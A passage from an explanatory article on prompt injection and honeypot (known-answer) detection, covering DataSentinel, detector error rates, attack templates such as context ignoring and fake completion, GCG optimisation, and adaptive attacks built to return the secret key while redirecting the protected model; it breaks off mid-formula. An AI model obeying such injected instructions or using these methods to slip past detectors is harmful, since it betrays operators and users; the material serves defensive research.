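# Honeypot detection of prompt injection and how it holds up against adaptive attacks

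## Prompt injection, detectors and how their errors are counted

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to a text called the prompt. The attacker puts an instruction into material that the software will pass to the model, such as a web page, an email or a résumé, and the model follows that instruction instead of doing the job its operator set. Honeypot detection is a defence that tests a document before the main model receives it. The defender gives the document to a second, expendable model, along with a small task whose answer only the defender knows. If this model does not return the answer, the defender assumes that the document contains a competing instruction. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how far that inference holds once an attacker knows about the test, and much of the disagreement is about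 error rates.

### How a web page redirects a model

A search service that summarises web pages might send a model a single prompt containing an instruction, such as "summarise the following pages", followed by the text of the pages. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls one of those pages and adds a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and tell users to visit a certain address for more information. The summary then sends readers to the attacker's site, although the attacker changed only their own page and not the search service.

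Prompt injection works because the model receives the instruction and the page as one string of text. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to the lack of a strict boundary between the two. The model has to infer from wording and context whether a sentence is data to process or an instruction to follow, and it has no reliable built-in way to tell them apart. Attacks can succeed even when the parts are labelled. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested five attacks on GPT-4 with instruction and data under the separate role labels that its interface provides, and all five still worked. The injected text doesn't have to be visible to people either. A job applicant can print it on a résumé in white letters on a white background, and software that converts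 the PDF to text will still extract it.

### Two tasks in one prompt

The 2023 benchmark also supplied the vocabulary that later work has kept. The target task is the one the application is meant to do; the injected task is the one the attacker wants done instead. Each is a triple of instruction, data and desired output. For the search service the two triples look like this:

| | Target task | Injected task |
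|---|---|---|
| Instruction | $s_t$: summarise the following pages | $s_e$: send users to this address |
| Data | $x_t$: the text of the pages | $x_e$: the attacker's address |
| Desired output | $y_t$: a faithful summary | $y_e$: a reply that contains the address |

The protected model $f$ is the language model that does the application's work, and $||$ joins two texts. When the data is clean, the application sends $s_t||x_t$ to $f$, which should return something equivalent in meaning to $y_t$. The attacker replaces $x_t$ with contaminated data $x_c$, which contains the injected prompt, and succeeds when $f(s_t||x_c) = y_e$. The attacker controls only the data and cannot change the instruction $s_t$ or the model.

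The definition is less clear-cut when the injected task is of the same kind as the target task, such as when both ask whether a film review is positive. The attacker may then need no instruction, because carefully altered data can make the model give a wrong answer while it still performs the target task. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues class this as an adversarial example, an older kind of attack familiar from image classifiers, and concede that their detector is less effective against it.

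### Prevention and detection

Prevention methods are meant to keep the protected model on its target task even when the data is contaminated. Some change the prompt by paraphrasing the data, enclosing it in quotation marks, or repeating the target instruction after it. Others retrain the model on examples of attacks so that it ignores instructions in the data.

Detection leaves the protected model unchanged and puts a separate component in front of it that classifies incoming data as clean or contaminated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, describe the detector as usually acting as a gateway, which blocks what it classifies as an injection and forwards the rest unchanged. The honeypot test is a detector of this kind. Its decoy, the detection model, can be a different model from the protected one.

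Liu and colleagues compared ten defences in 2023, five for prevention and five for detection, and judged none sufficient. The prevention methods stopped too few attacks, damaged the application's ordinary work, or both. The best detector caught contaminated data well in some settings but missed a large fraction of it in many others. In a further approach, which Choudhary and colleagues call system-level defence, the designer assumes that the model will sometimes follow an injection and restricts what the surrounding software lets it do.

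Detectors differ in what they examine. A prompted classifier is a general-purpose model that the defender asks whether a text contains injected instructions. A fine-tuned classifier, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, is trained further on labelled clean and contaminated examples and outputs a label or a score. Known-answer detection, the honeypot test, gives the detection model a planted instruction and checks whether it returns the expected answer. A detector can also check a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output, for signs that an instruction in the data is influencing the model. Choudhary and colleagues recommend research into a model's internal processing because they think output alone is too weak a basis for a security guarantee.

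### Misses, false alarms and successful attacks

Two rates describe a detector's mistakes:

- False positive rate (FPR) = clean inputs flagged as contaminated ÷ all clean inputs
- False negative rate (FNR) = contaminated inputs passed as clean ÷ all contaminated inputs

The rates of missed attacks and false alarms mean little separately, since a detector that flags everything never misses an attack. Prompt Guard came close to doing this in the 2025 tests by Liu and colleagues. It caught every input they contaminated with an algorithmically optimised attack, but it also flagged between 60% and 100% of clean inputs, depending on the target task. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports the opposite failure on another collection of texts, where two variants of Prompt Guard at their default settings missed more than 90% of the attacks. The two studies may have used different versions, which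 would explain part of the gap. Still, a detector's error rate on one body of text can be very different from its rate on another.

Detectors can flag clean text because documents contain harmless instructions, and chatbot users may paste their own instructions into the text they want processed. Shire and Kim trained a classifier that scored above 0.98 on held-out test data by the F1 measure, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. It also blocked roughly a third of the harmless, security-related prompts that they took from public collections. They chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figure does not estimate the false alarm rate in everyday traffic.

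The FNR counts what gets past the detector. What the attacker achieves is another matter, because a document that passes still has to redirect the protected model. The attack success value (ASV) covers that step. In the 2023 version, Liu and colleagues ran the protected model on contaminated data and scored its reply against the output the attacker wanted, using whatever measure suits the injected task: 1 or 0 for a right or wrong label, a degree of word overlap for a summary. Choudhary and colleagues put the detector into the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

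$$\text{ASV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \text{pass}(x_c)\cdot M\big(f(s_t||x_c),\,y_e\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test cases, each a contaminated input paired with a target task. The term $\text{pass}(x_c)$ is 1 if the detector lets the input through and 0 if the input is flagged, and $M$ is the task score between 0 and 1. An input adds to the total only if it gets past the detector and its task score is above 0.

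ASV is also limited by how well the protected model does the injected task when asked openly. With Llama 3 8B as the protected model and no detector, Liu and colleagues measured an ASV of 0.14 for grammar correction under a strong hand-written attack. The model scored only 0.20 on grammar correction without any attack, so the low ASV does not show that the attack was harmless. For sentiment analysis, the ASV was 0.89 and the score without an attack was 0.92. Some researchers avoid this problem by recording only whether each attack succeeds. *LongPIBench* (2026) defines the resulting attack success rate as the fraction of contaminated inputs for which the injected task is achieved.

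A miss gives the attacker what they want only if the protected model then obeys the injected instruction, so a detector can miss most attacks even though few of them succeed. In a 2025 experiment, Liu and colleagues took models that other researchers had hardened against injection with two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, and used each as both detection model and protected model in a plain known-answer test. The target task was hate detection, the injected task was sentiment analysis, and an algorithm optimised part of the attack text. The detector's FNR was 99% with StruQ and 95% with SecAlign, but only 5% and 4% of the missed inputs led the protected model to complete the injected task.

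An injection that the model does not follow can still spoil the answer the user asked for, and ASV does not measure that damage. Under attack, performance on hate detection fell from 0.65 to 0.45 with StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 with SecAlign.

### Rare attacks and the share of alarms that are real

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are, although FPR and FNR do not. Suppose an application screens 100,000 documents, of which one in 1,000 is contaminated, and can use either of two detectors that miss 10% of the contaminated documents. Plain known-answer detection has an FPR of 0.10, and DataSentinel, a version that uses a model trained for detection by Liu and colleagues, has an FPR of 0.01. These are the highest FPRs they measured for each detector across seven target tasks, while the attack rate and the FNR are assumptions.

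| | FPR 0.10 | FPR 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated documents | 100 | 100 |
| Contaminated documents flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Clean documents | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Clean documents flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| All alarms | 10,080 | 1,089 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 8.3% |

A person who checks alarms by hand would open 112 documents for every real attack with the first detector and about 12 with the second. If the gateway instead blocks flagged documents without review, the table's fourth row is the number of clean documents that never reach the protected model. Catching every attack (an FNR of zero) would raise the share of the second detector's alarms that are real only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

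The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use in an equivalent form, is

$$\text{share of real alarms} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are contaminated. When $\pi$ is small, false alarms make up most of the denominator unless the FPR is smaller still. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same numbers for defences against deception in general and adds a case with an FPR of 0.001, where 47.4% of alarms are real. So at this attack rate a detector needs to flag fewer than one clean document in 1,000 before its alarms are more often right than wrong.

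Holding the FNR fixed favors the better detector, because a defender using a classifier that outputs a score lowers the FPR by raising the alarm threshold, which lets more attacks through. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) treats a low FPR as the setting that matters for a detector that screens everything an AI agent's tools return, since nearly all of that text is harmless. It therefore reports how many attacks a detector catches at an FPR of 1%. The detectors in *From Detection to Decision* caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at that FPR.

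Attacks are much more common in published test sets than in the example's traffic. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that inspect the record of an agent's actions, and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. In their own experiments, one detector ranked an attacked session above a clean one 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2% it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

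The DataSentinel evaluation is even more lopsided, with 35,700 contaminated inputs and 700 clean ones, 100 for each target task. The imbalance does not bias either rate, but the FPR, which matters most when attacks are rare, is estimated from the much smaller sample. The published figures for DataSentinel amount to one false alarm in 700, which is a good result but is based on few inputs. A detector with a true FPR of 0.01 would raise no false alarms on a batch of 100 clean documents more than a third of the time. A measured FPR of 0.00 on any one task therefore cannot distinguish a true FPR of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000. In the worked example, 8% of alarms are real at the higher FPR and 47% at the lower.

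## The honeypot test: a planted instruction with a known answer

Known-answer detection takes little compute because it needs only one call to a language model and one search for a string in the output. Most of its errors come from how the model behaves during that call.

### One query, step by step

For each document, the defender does the following:

1. Draw a random string, the secret key. Liu and colleagues used seven characters in 2025, such as DGDSGNH.
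2. Write the key into a decoy instruction, such as "Repeat DGDSGNH once while ignoring the following text:".
3. Append the untrusted document to the decoy instruction.
4. Send the combined text to the detection model once.
5. Search the output for the key. If the key is missing, flag the document as contaminated. If it is there, pass the document on to the protected model.

Write $g$ for the detection model, $k$ for the key and $s_d(k)$ for the decoy instruction that contains it. The rule for a document $x$ is then

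$$\text{verdict}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{contaminated} & \text{if } k \notin g(s_d(k)||x) \\ \text{clean} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The output only has to contain the key, so a clean document still passes if the model puts the key in a polite sentence. A contaminated document also passes if the model returns the key and then carries out the injected task.

The key has to be secret because an attacker who knew it could tell the model to print it. Seven capital letters allow about 8 billion keys, which makes guessing impractical. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the key but does know the template of the decoy instruction and the internal parameters of both models.

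The detection model never receives the target instruction, so one detector can serve both a summariser and a spam filter, and an outside company can run it for applications it did not build. On the hardware that Liu and colleagues used, a query to the detection model took about 1.6 seconds on average, while the protected model took 15.3 seconds for its task.

### A film review with and without an injection

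Liu and colleagues illustrate the test with a one-sentence film review about two misfits who are magnificent together. The detection model receives the decoy instruction followed by the review and returns DGDSGNH. Because this output contains the key, the test classifies the review as clean.

In the contaminated version, the attacker has added an instruction after the same sentence, asking for the sentiment of the text that follows to be labeled as positive or negative, and then a second, scathing review. The detection model returns only "negative". Because the key is missing, the defender flags the document.

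The output also shows which task the model carried out. The original review is full of praise, so "negative" is the correct label only for the attacker's review. In the notation of target and injected tasks, the model followed $s_e$ on the data $x_e$ and produced $y_e$. The attack used no special wording to override the decoy. However, the model in this example had been trained with DataSentinel, and an untrained model does not always respond this clearly.

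### Susceptibility as the sensor

Unlike a prevention method, known-answer detection needs a model that follows injected instructions, because the key disappears only if the model obeys them. StruQ and SecAlign are trained to resist injection, so they have very high miss rates when used as detection models.

The decoy replaces the target task with one that has exactly one right answer, so the defender can check the answer without understanding the document. A simpler defence is to check whether the application's own reply is a valid answer to the target task. This catches a spam filter that returns a poem, but almost any text could be a valid summary, and in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues the check missed every attack on summarisation and grammar correction. It also fails when the attacker wants a different label from the same classifier, because the wrong label is still valid.

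The verdict depends on two assumptions about the detection model:

- **An injected instruction displaces the decoy.** Given contaminated data, the model does the injected task and drops the defender's, so that $g(s_d(k)||x_c) = y_e$ and the key is absent.
- **The key appears only if the model obeyed the decoy.** Otherwise a returned key would not be evidence that the data is clean.

A defender can measure how often injections override the planted instruction, at least for known attacks. The assumption about the key is harder to guarantee. Choudhary and colleagues broke it with an injection that itself tells the detection model to return the key.

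The defender also needs the model to return the key reliably when the data is clean. If it doesn't, the test blocks a harmless document.

### From a 2022 post to a benchmark

Both research groups credit the idea to a 2022 Twitter post by Yohei Nakajima. Liu and colleagues turned it into a defined procedure and tested it in their benchmark, which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024.

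The benchmark has seven tasks: duplicate sentence detection, grammar correction, hate detection, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), sentiment analysis, spam detection and summarisation. Each serves as both target and injected task, which gives 49 combinations. For every task, the researchers drew 100 examples as target data and another 100 as injected data. They sampled 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs for each combination to reduce computation. When both tasks were the same kind of classification, they chose examples with different correct labels so that the answer would show which text the model had processed.

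The evaluation used GPT-4 as the detection model for known-answer detection. The table gives the method's false positive rate and its false negative rates against four hand-written attacks. Plain injection adds only the injected task. Context ignoring first tells the model to disregard earlier instructions, and fake completion adds a made-up answer so that the target task looks finished. The combined attack uses both, along with line breaks.

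| Target task | FPR | FNR, combined | FNR, plain | FNR, context ignoring | FNR, fake completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grammar correction | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Hate detection | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Language inference | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
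| Spam detection | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Summarisation | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The figures for the combined attack are averages over all seven injected tasks. For the other attacks, the injected task was always sentiment analysis.

Against the combined attack, the detector missed just under 4% of contaminated inputs on average. No other detector performed nearly as well on both missed attacks and false alarms. Asking GPT-4 whether a text was safe to pass on caught every attack, but flagged between 15% and 93% of clean inputs, depending on the task. Two detectors that looked for improbable wording raised few false alarms but missed between 40% and 100% of attacks.

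Without a detector, the combined attack was the most successful of the five, but some of the weaker attacks got past the detector far more often than it did. With grammar correction as the target task, the detector classified 76% of the context-ignoring attacks as clean, and the protected model did the injected task correctly in 92% of those cases. About 70% of the context-ignoring attacks therefore both evaded the detector and succeeded.

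A small formatting detail seems to explain much of the difference. One attack in the benchmark puts a special character, such as a line break, before a plain injected instruction. The detector caught this attack every time on all seven target tasks. Without the character, it missed 53% of the attacks on grammar correction. Liu and colleagues conclude that inputs with these characters overwrite the decoy and that many inputs without them do not, but they do not explain why. Their decoy instruction ended with a line break and the word "Text:", so the model may have treated another line break as the end of the passage it was supposed to ignore.

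An attacker loses little by leaving the character out. With no detector in place, plain injection had an average ASV of 0.62 on GPT-4, and adding the character raised it only to 0.66. The low miss rate against the combined attack is therefore weak evidence of how the test would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried only one decoy instruction and had not tested adaptive attacks. They suggested looking for decoys that injected instructions overwrite more easily.

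### Where an untrained detection model goes wrong

The test misses an injection when the detection model still follows the decoy instruction. This can happen even when the protected model is the same model and goes on to follow the injection, as the grammar correction results show. Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that a model's response to an injected instruction depends on the context, which differs between the two calls. The injection competes with a request to repeat seven letters in the detection call and with a request to correct grammar in the protected model's call. The test measures susceptibility only in the detection call, but the defender needs to know how susceptible the model is in the grammar correction call.

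The wording of the decoy probably contributes to the misses. It instructs the model to ignore the text that follows, which makes the model less likely to start discussing a clean document but also directs it to ignore any injection. Removing that instruction might catch more attacks but cause more false alarms, though Liu and colleagues did not run that comparison.

False alarms can arise when the model miscopies the key. Because the key has no meaning, the model has to copy it letter by letter, and one slip is enough to flag a clean document. Such slips are easy to make. The DataSentinel paper itself prints its key as DGDSGHN in the list of settings and as DGDSGNH in the film review example. The model can also omit the key because it comments on the document or declines to respond to it.

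The false alarm rate seems to depend on the model. GPT-4 failed to return the key on 7 of 700 clean inputs in the earlier benchmark. Untrained Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, failed on 52 of 700 in the 2025 tests. The comparison is rough because the two studies drew different examples, though they used the same seven tasks and nearly the same decoy instruction. All seven of GPT-4's false alarms came from hate detection, where the input may be offensive. Some of these may have been refusals, but the published rates do not separate refusals from copying errors.

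Another kind of false alarm occurs when the model is able to copy but instead follows a harmless instruction in the document. The test detects a competing instruction regardless of who wrote it or why. In the film review example, the injected sentence only asks for a sentiment label, and the verdict would be the same if a teacher had written it into a worksheet. For chatbot users who paste in their own instructions, Liu and colleagues suggest that the detector could consider the chat history. That might show that the instruction came from the user, but it would not show whether an instruction in a manual or web page written by someone else is harmless.

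The published false positive rates are little help in judging this problem, because the clean inputs were mostly texts such as news sentences, film reviews and short messages. The text messages include some spam, which counts as clean because it contains no injected prompt. Spam often urges people to call a number or send a reply, yet untrained Mistral-7B raised only one false alarm in 100 on that collection. Instructions meant for people may distract a model less than tasks it can carry out immediately, but this is weak evidence because the sample also contained ordinary messages.

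DataSentinel's minimax training, in which the detection model learns from simulated attacks, is meant to reduce both misses and lost keys. The paper still lists false alarms from harmless instructions as a limitation. Training a model to follow embedded instructions more readily could make these false alarms more common.

### Fake tools as tripwires

In network security, a honeypot is a resource that has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) applies this idea to agents, language models that act through tools such as a function for sending email. The defender adds fake tools to the agent's list, with names like admin_shell that might attract an attacker. If the agent calls one, the defender concludes that it is following an injected instruction.

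The alarm works in the opposite way from known-answer detection, which warns the defender when an expected response is missing. The alarm also comes later, after the agent has begun to act on the injection.

Munirathinam claims that calls to these fake tools have a precision of 100%, meaning that every alarm is real, because no harmless request leads to them. This claim is based on the design, not on a measurement. An agent legitimately asked to repair a server might well choose a tool called admin_shell without any injection. The detector, which is part of the open-source library prompt-shield, also raises an alarm when a text mentions one of the fake names. An article about the library could trigger it, as could Munirathinam's paper, which lists all five default names.

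The larger uncertainty is how many attacks the fake tools would miss. They would miss an injection that makes the agent forward private messages through its ordinary email tool. An attacker who has read the source code can also avoid the default names, although operators can replace these with their own. The detector was only a design when the paper first appeared in April 2026. The July revision added working code and twenty unit tests, which check that the software behaves as intended. Munirathinam left the detector out of the benchmark comparison because it needs records of tool calls and the comparison used text. It has no measured FPR or FNR to compare with those of known-answer detection.

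### Servers that lure attacking agents

The word honeypot also refers to decoy servers that attract AI agents sent to break into computers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) set up deliberately vulnerable machines open to login attempts over SSH, a remote login protocol. They placed prompt injections in the login message, in the output of common commands and in some files. An ordinary attack program could not interpret these instructions, but a language model might follow them and so show that the attacker was an AI agent. Because a human intruder could also follow them, they timed the replies. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read and type.

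The servers recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts in about three months, and Reworr and Volkov identified eight of them as potential AI agents. The true number may be lower, because the pauses in one of the sessions they describe often exceeded ten seconds, which suggests a human.

These servers rely on the same weakness as known-answer detection but reverse the roles. The defender writes an injection for the attacker's model to read, in order to identify the visitor. A company can use such a server to learn something about its attackers, but not to protect its own summariser from a contaminated web page that it retrieves.

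Newer decoy servers depend less on injection because models have become better at resisting it. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built services that give visitors something valuable, such as login credentials, only after they supply information, such as a written change record. The record's wording helps identify the model that wrote it. By combining such clues with the model name the agent gave, the researchers picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. Their method had to work on whatever model the attacker used, whereas a defender who uses known-answer detection chooses the detection model and can keep or train one that still follows injected instructions.

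## How injected text is written: fixed templates and optimised tokens

The honeypot test relies on the detection model's reaction to injected text, so its miss rate depends on how attackers write that text. In a heuristic attack, the attacker fills in a fixed template. In an optimisation attack, an algorithm chooses the text piece by piece to suit a particular model. Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel against six heuristic attacks and three optimisation attacks.

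### What the templates exploit

The common templates share one layout:

$$x_c = x_t||z||s_e||x_e$$

Each template places the target data first, then a separator $z$, then the injected prompt. The separator is a short string meant to make the model move on to the injected task. The templates differ only in this separator.

Plain insertion leaves it empty. The attack then relies entirely on the model's readiness to carry out an instruction wherever it finds one.

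An escape-character attack uses layout instead of words. *Robustness via Referencing* (2025) distinguishes two versions: one imitates a command to delete the preceding text, and the other adds a new line or a gap. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) compare a line break in a prompt to one in ordinary writing, where it marks the end of a paragraph.

Context ignoring works because models accept instructions about their other instructions. The separator cancels the target task, and the model has no reliable way to check who has the authority to do that. Fake completion supplies a made-up answer to the target task without mentioning that task's instruction. A new request normally follows an answer in a conversation, so the model treats the injected prompt as the next task. The combined attack joins these techniques in one prompt.

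*Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) gives success rates for the five templates on three models. The "repeated" columns show results when the application uses a simple prevention method, repeating the target instruction after the data.

| Template | Llama 3 8B | Repeated | Qwen2 7B | Repeated | Llama 3.1 8B | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insertion | 11% | <1% | 92% | 5% | 86% | 3% |
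| Context ignoring | 53% | 9% | 96% | 6% | 91% | 3% |
| Escape characters | 88% | 50% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 23% |
| Fake completion | 75% | 7% | 100% | 34% | 95% | 3% |
| Combined | 86% | 21% | 100% | 35% | 92% | 10% |

The most effective template depends on the model and the defence. Without a defence, escape characters worked best on Llama 3 but worst on Llama 3.1, where fake completion worked best. Repeating the instruction as a defence cut fake completion's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 95% to 3%, but escape characters still worked 23% of the time, so an attacker who knew about the defence would switch templates.

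Combining the devices doesn't always help. On Llama 3, escape characters alone beat the combination, with and without the defence. Liu and colleagues tested the same model with other tasks and another scoring method, and found that the combined attack did best, with an average ASV of 0.55. The next best template, fake completion, had 0.38.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Templates rely on a person's guess about what a model will obey, whereas an optimisation attack searches for text that lowers the loss, a number measuring how far the model is from producing the output the attacker wants. The standard algorithm for this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The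 attack placed a string of 20 tokens (the units in which a model reads and writes, often words or parts of words) after the request and searched for tokens that made a compliant answer likely.

The attacker first fixes a desired output. In a jailbreak this is an opening phrase that agrees to the request; in prompt injection it is $y_e$. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of the whole output is a product, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

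$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the complete input and $y_1$ to $y_H$ are the tokens of the desired output. Suppose the desired output has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. If a change to the input raises the first probability to 0.9, the product becomes 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.43.

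Finding such a change is hard because tokens are discrete. An algorithm can adjust a pixel slightly, but it can only swap one token for another. Trying every replacement at every position would reveal the best single swap, at a prohibitive cost. GCG therefore uses the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the input, to decide which swaps are worth trying. Each step runs as follows:

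1. Represent each token in the adjustable string as a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a 1 at the current token. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors. This gives an estimate, for every position and every possible replacement, of what the swap would do to the loss.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ replacements with the most favourable estimates.
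3. Create $B$ candidate strings. Each is a copy of the current string with one token, at a random position, swapped for a random entry from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and calculate its exact loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start the next step from it.

The exact calculation corrects for errors in the gradient estimate. A gradient is a straight-line approximation that holds only for very small changes, and replacing one word with another isn't a small change. The algorithm is greedy because it takes the best candidate at each step without looking ahead. It doesn't compare that candidate with the string it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

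Drawing candidates from all positions greatly improves the attack. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picked a single position before each step and tested replacements only there. With the same number of candidates per step, it got Vicuna-7B, an open model, to output an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG. On Llama 2 7B, the figures were 3% and 57%.

### What a run costs

By default, Zou and colleagues optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps, with a shortlist of 256 replacements per position and 512 candidates per step. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives these totals:

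| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Possible single swaps | 20 × 32,000 | 640,000 |
| Swaps on the shortlists | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
| Candidates tested in one step | | 512 |
| Candidates tested in a full run | 500 × 512 | 256,000 |
| Average swaps per position in a full run | 500 ÷ 20 | 25 |

Each step tests at most a tenth of the shortlisted swaps and fewer than one in 1,000 of all possible swaps. A full run also needs 500 gradient computations and produces one string of 20 tokens.

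Each step changes only one token, so the number of steps limits how much the text can change. In a 150-token text, 50 steps leave at least 100 tokens unchanged. Liu and colleagues gave their optimised adaptive attack on DataSentinel 50 steps, a tenth of the original default, although the attack could alter any part of the contaminated input. The simulated attacker in DataSentinel's training had only ten steps per round. The failure of such a short attack may mean that the detector is strong or only that the attack stopped too early.

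Optimising a string for longer can make it less effective against models that were not used in the optimisation. When Zou and colleagues optimised a string on four open models at once, the loss fell steeply in the first half of the run and then levelled off. The string's success on other models rose during the first half and then started to decline. Zou and colleagues suspected that the later token swaps had overfitted the string to the four models.

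### What Universal, NeuralExec and PLeak optimise

A person attempting a jailbreak writes the request, so they know most of the text around the optimised string, but someone who contaminates a web page usually doesn't know the target instruction or what other text the application will add. The three optimisation attacks in the DataSentinel evaluation come from papers that deal with this uncertainty by optimising over many examples.

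The Universal attack comes from *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind DataSentinel. It searches for one string that lowers the total loss over several instructions and data samples. The search uses a version of GCG with momentum, which adds the previous step's gradient to the new one at each step. With 256 candidates per step and 1,000 steps, it tests as many candidates as a default GCG run, but it evaluates each one on five training examples, for a total of 1.28 million evaluations. The resulting strings succeeded about half the time on Llama 2 7B, averaged over tasks and attack goals.

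In the original attack, the injected content consists entirely of a 150-token optimised string. The DataSentinel evaluation instead uses the method to produce one separator that the attacker can place between any target data and any injected prompt.

Some of the outputs that Liu, Yu and colleagues optimise for begin with the attacker's content and then answer the user. A detection model that reacted the same way would carry out both tasks and return the key, so known-answer detection would miss the injection.

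NeuralExec optimises a wrapper around the injected prompt. In one configuration, the wrapper has 15 tokens before the prompt and five after it. The attacker can put any instruction inside, so Pasquini and colleagues trained the wrapper on instructions from a pool of about 50,000, in prompts assembled from roughly a million possible combinations. The desired output is the model's response to the injected instruction alone. Their version of GCG swaps several tokens at a time at first, then one at a time, and usually finishes within 150 to 250 steps.

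NeuralExec also bars line breaks from its wrapper, because software that retrieves documents for a model often splits them at line breaks and could separate the wrapper from its instruction. It therefore lacks the line breaks that made plain injections easy for known-answer detection to catch in the 2023 benchmark, though its other tokens may be just as effective at stopping the model from following the decoy.

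*PLeak* (2024) aims only to make an application reveal its own instruction. It optimises the entire input on a shadow model, a stand-in that the attacker controls, and then sends the result to the real application. DataSentinel caught every PLeak input in its evaluation, although this method should in principle suit an attacker who faces a honeypot. The decoy instruction contains the key, so a detection model that repeated its instruction would return the key and the document would pass. PLeak may have failed because Liu and colleagues optimised these inputs against the protected model and its target instruction.

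Optimised text does not always beat a good template on an undefended model. On Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues measured an average ASV of 0.54 for both Universal and NeuralExec, against 0.55 for the combined template. The model scored only 0.57 on the injected tasks without any attack, so a better attack had little room to improve on these results. Pasquini and colleagues report improvements of 200% to 500% over hand-written attacks, but on a much wider range of prompts and injected instructions. For an attacker facing a detector, it matters more that optimisation can include the detector in the loss function.

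### What the attacker knows

How much of this an attacker can do depends on their access to the models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradients that GCG requires. At the next level, they can send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, which is enough to calculate a candidate's loss but not to build GCG's shortlists. At the lowest level, they see only the generated text and may have to rely on trial and error or on another language model that suggests rewrites.

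An application with a honeypot contains two models, and access to one does not imply access to the other. The attacker may also know the wording of the decoy instruction, the secret key, or neither. Published attacks make very different assumptions about this:

| Attack | Protected model | Detection model and decoy template | Secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates in the 2023 benchmark | No internal details | Not used | Unknown |
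| NeuralExec, original paper | White-box, target task unknown | No honeypot | No honeypot |
| Optimisation attacks in the main DataSentinel tests | White-box, target instruction known | Not used | Unknown |
| Optimised adaptive attack on DataSentinel | White-box, target instruction known | White-box, template known | Unknown |

The adaptive attack's assumptions follow a rule of cryptography. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows its design. DataSentinel's decoy template is published, and its detection model starts from one that anyone can download. The defender can, however, draw a new key for each document. An attacker who knows the template can still insert random keys and search for text that works with all of them, as the optimised adaptive attack on DataSentinel does.

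If the defender keeps the fine-tuned detection model private, the attacker can optimise the text on a similar model and hope that it also works on the private one. Zou and colleagues optimised several jailbreak strings on open models and tried them on commercial models from 2023. At least one string worked for 87% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 47% of those to GPT-4, but for only 2% of those to Claude 2.

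Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, assume an attacker with full access to the protected model and its system prompt, the application developer's standing instructions. They do not specify in their threat model whether the attacker knows about the detector, which reads the protected model's internal activations.

### Evading the detector as a second goal

An attack on an application with a honeypot has to produce two outputs from one text. The protected model must return $y_e$, and the detection model must return the key. Liu and colleagues put both goals into one objective. Written as a loss to minimise, for an attacker who knows the key, it is

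$$\min_{x_c}\; \Big[\,\ell\big(k,\, g(s_d||x_c)\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(y_e,\, f(s_t||x_c)\big)\Big]$$

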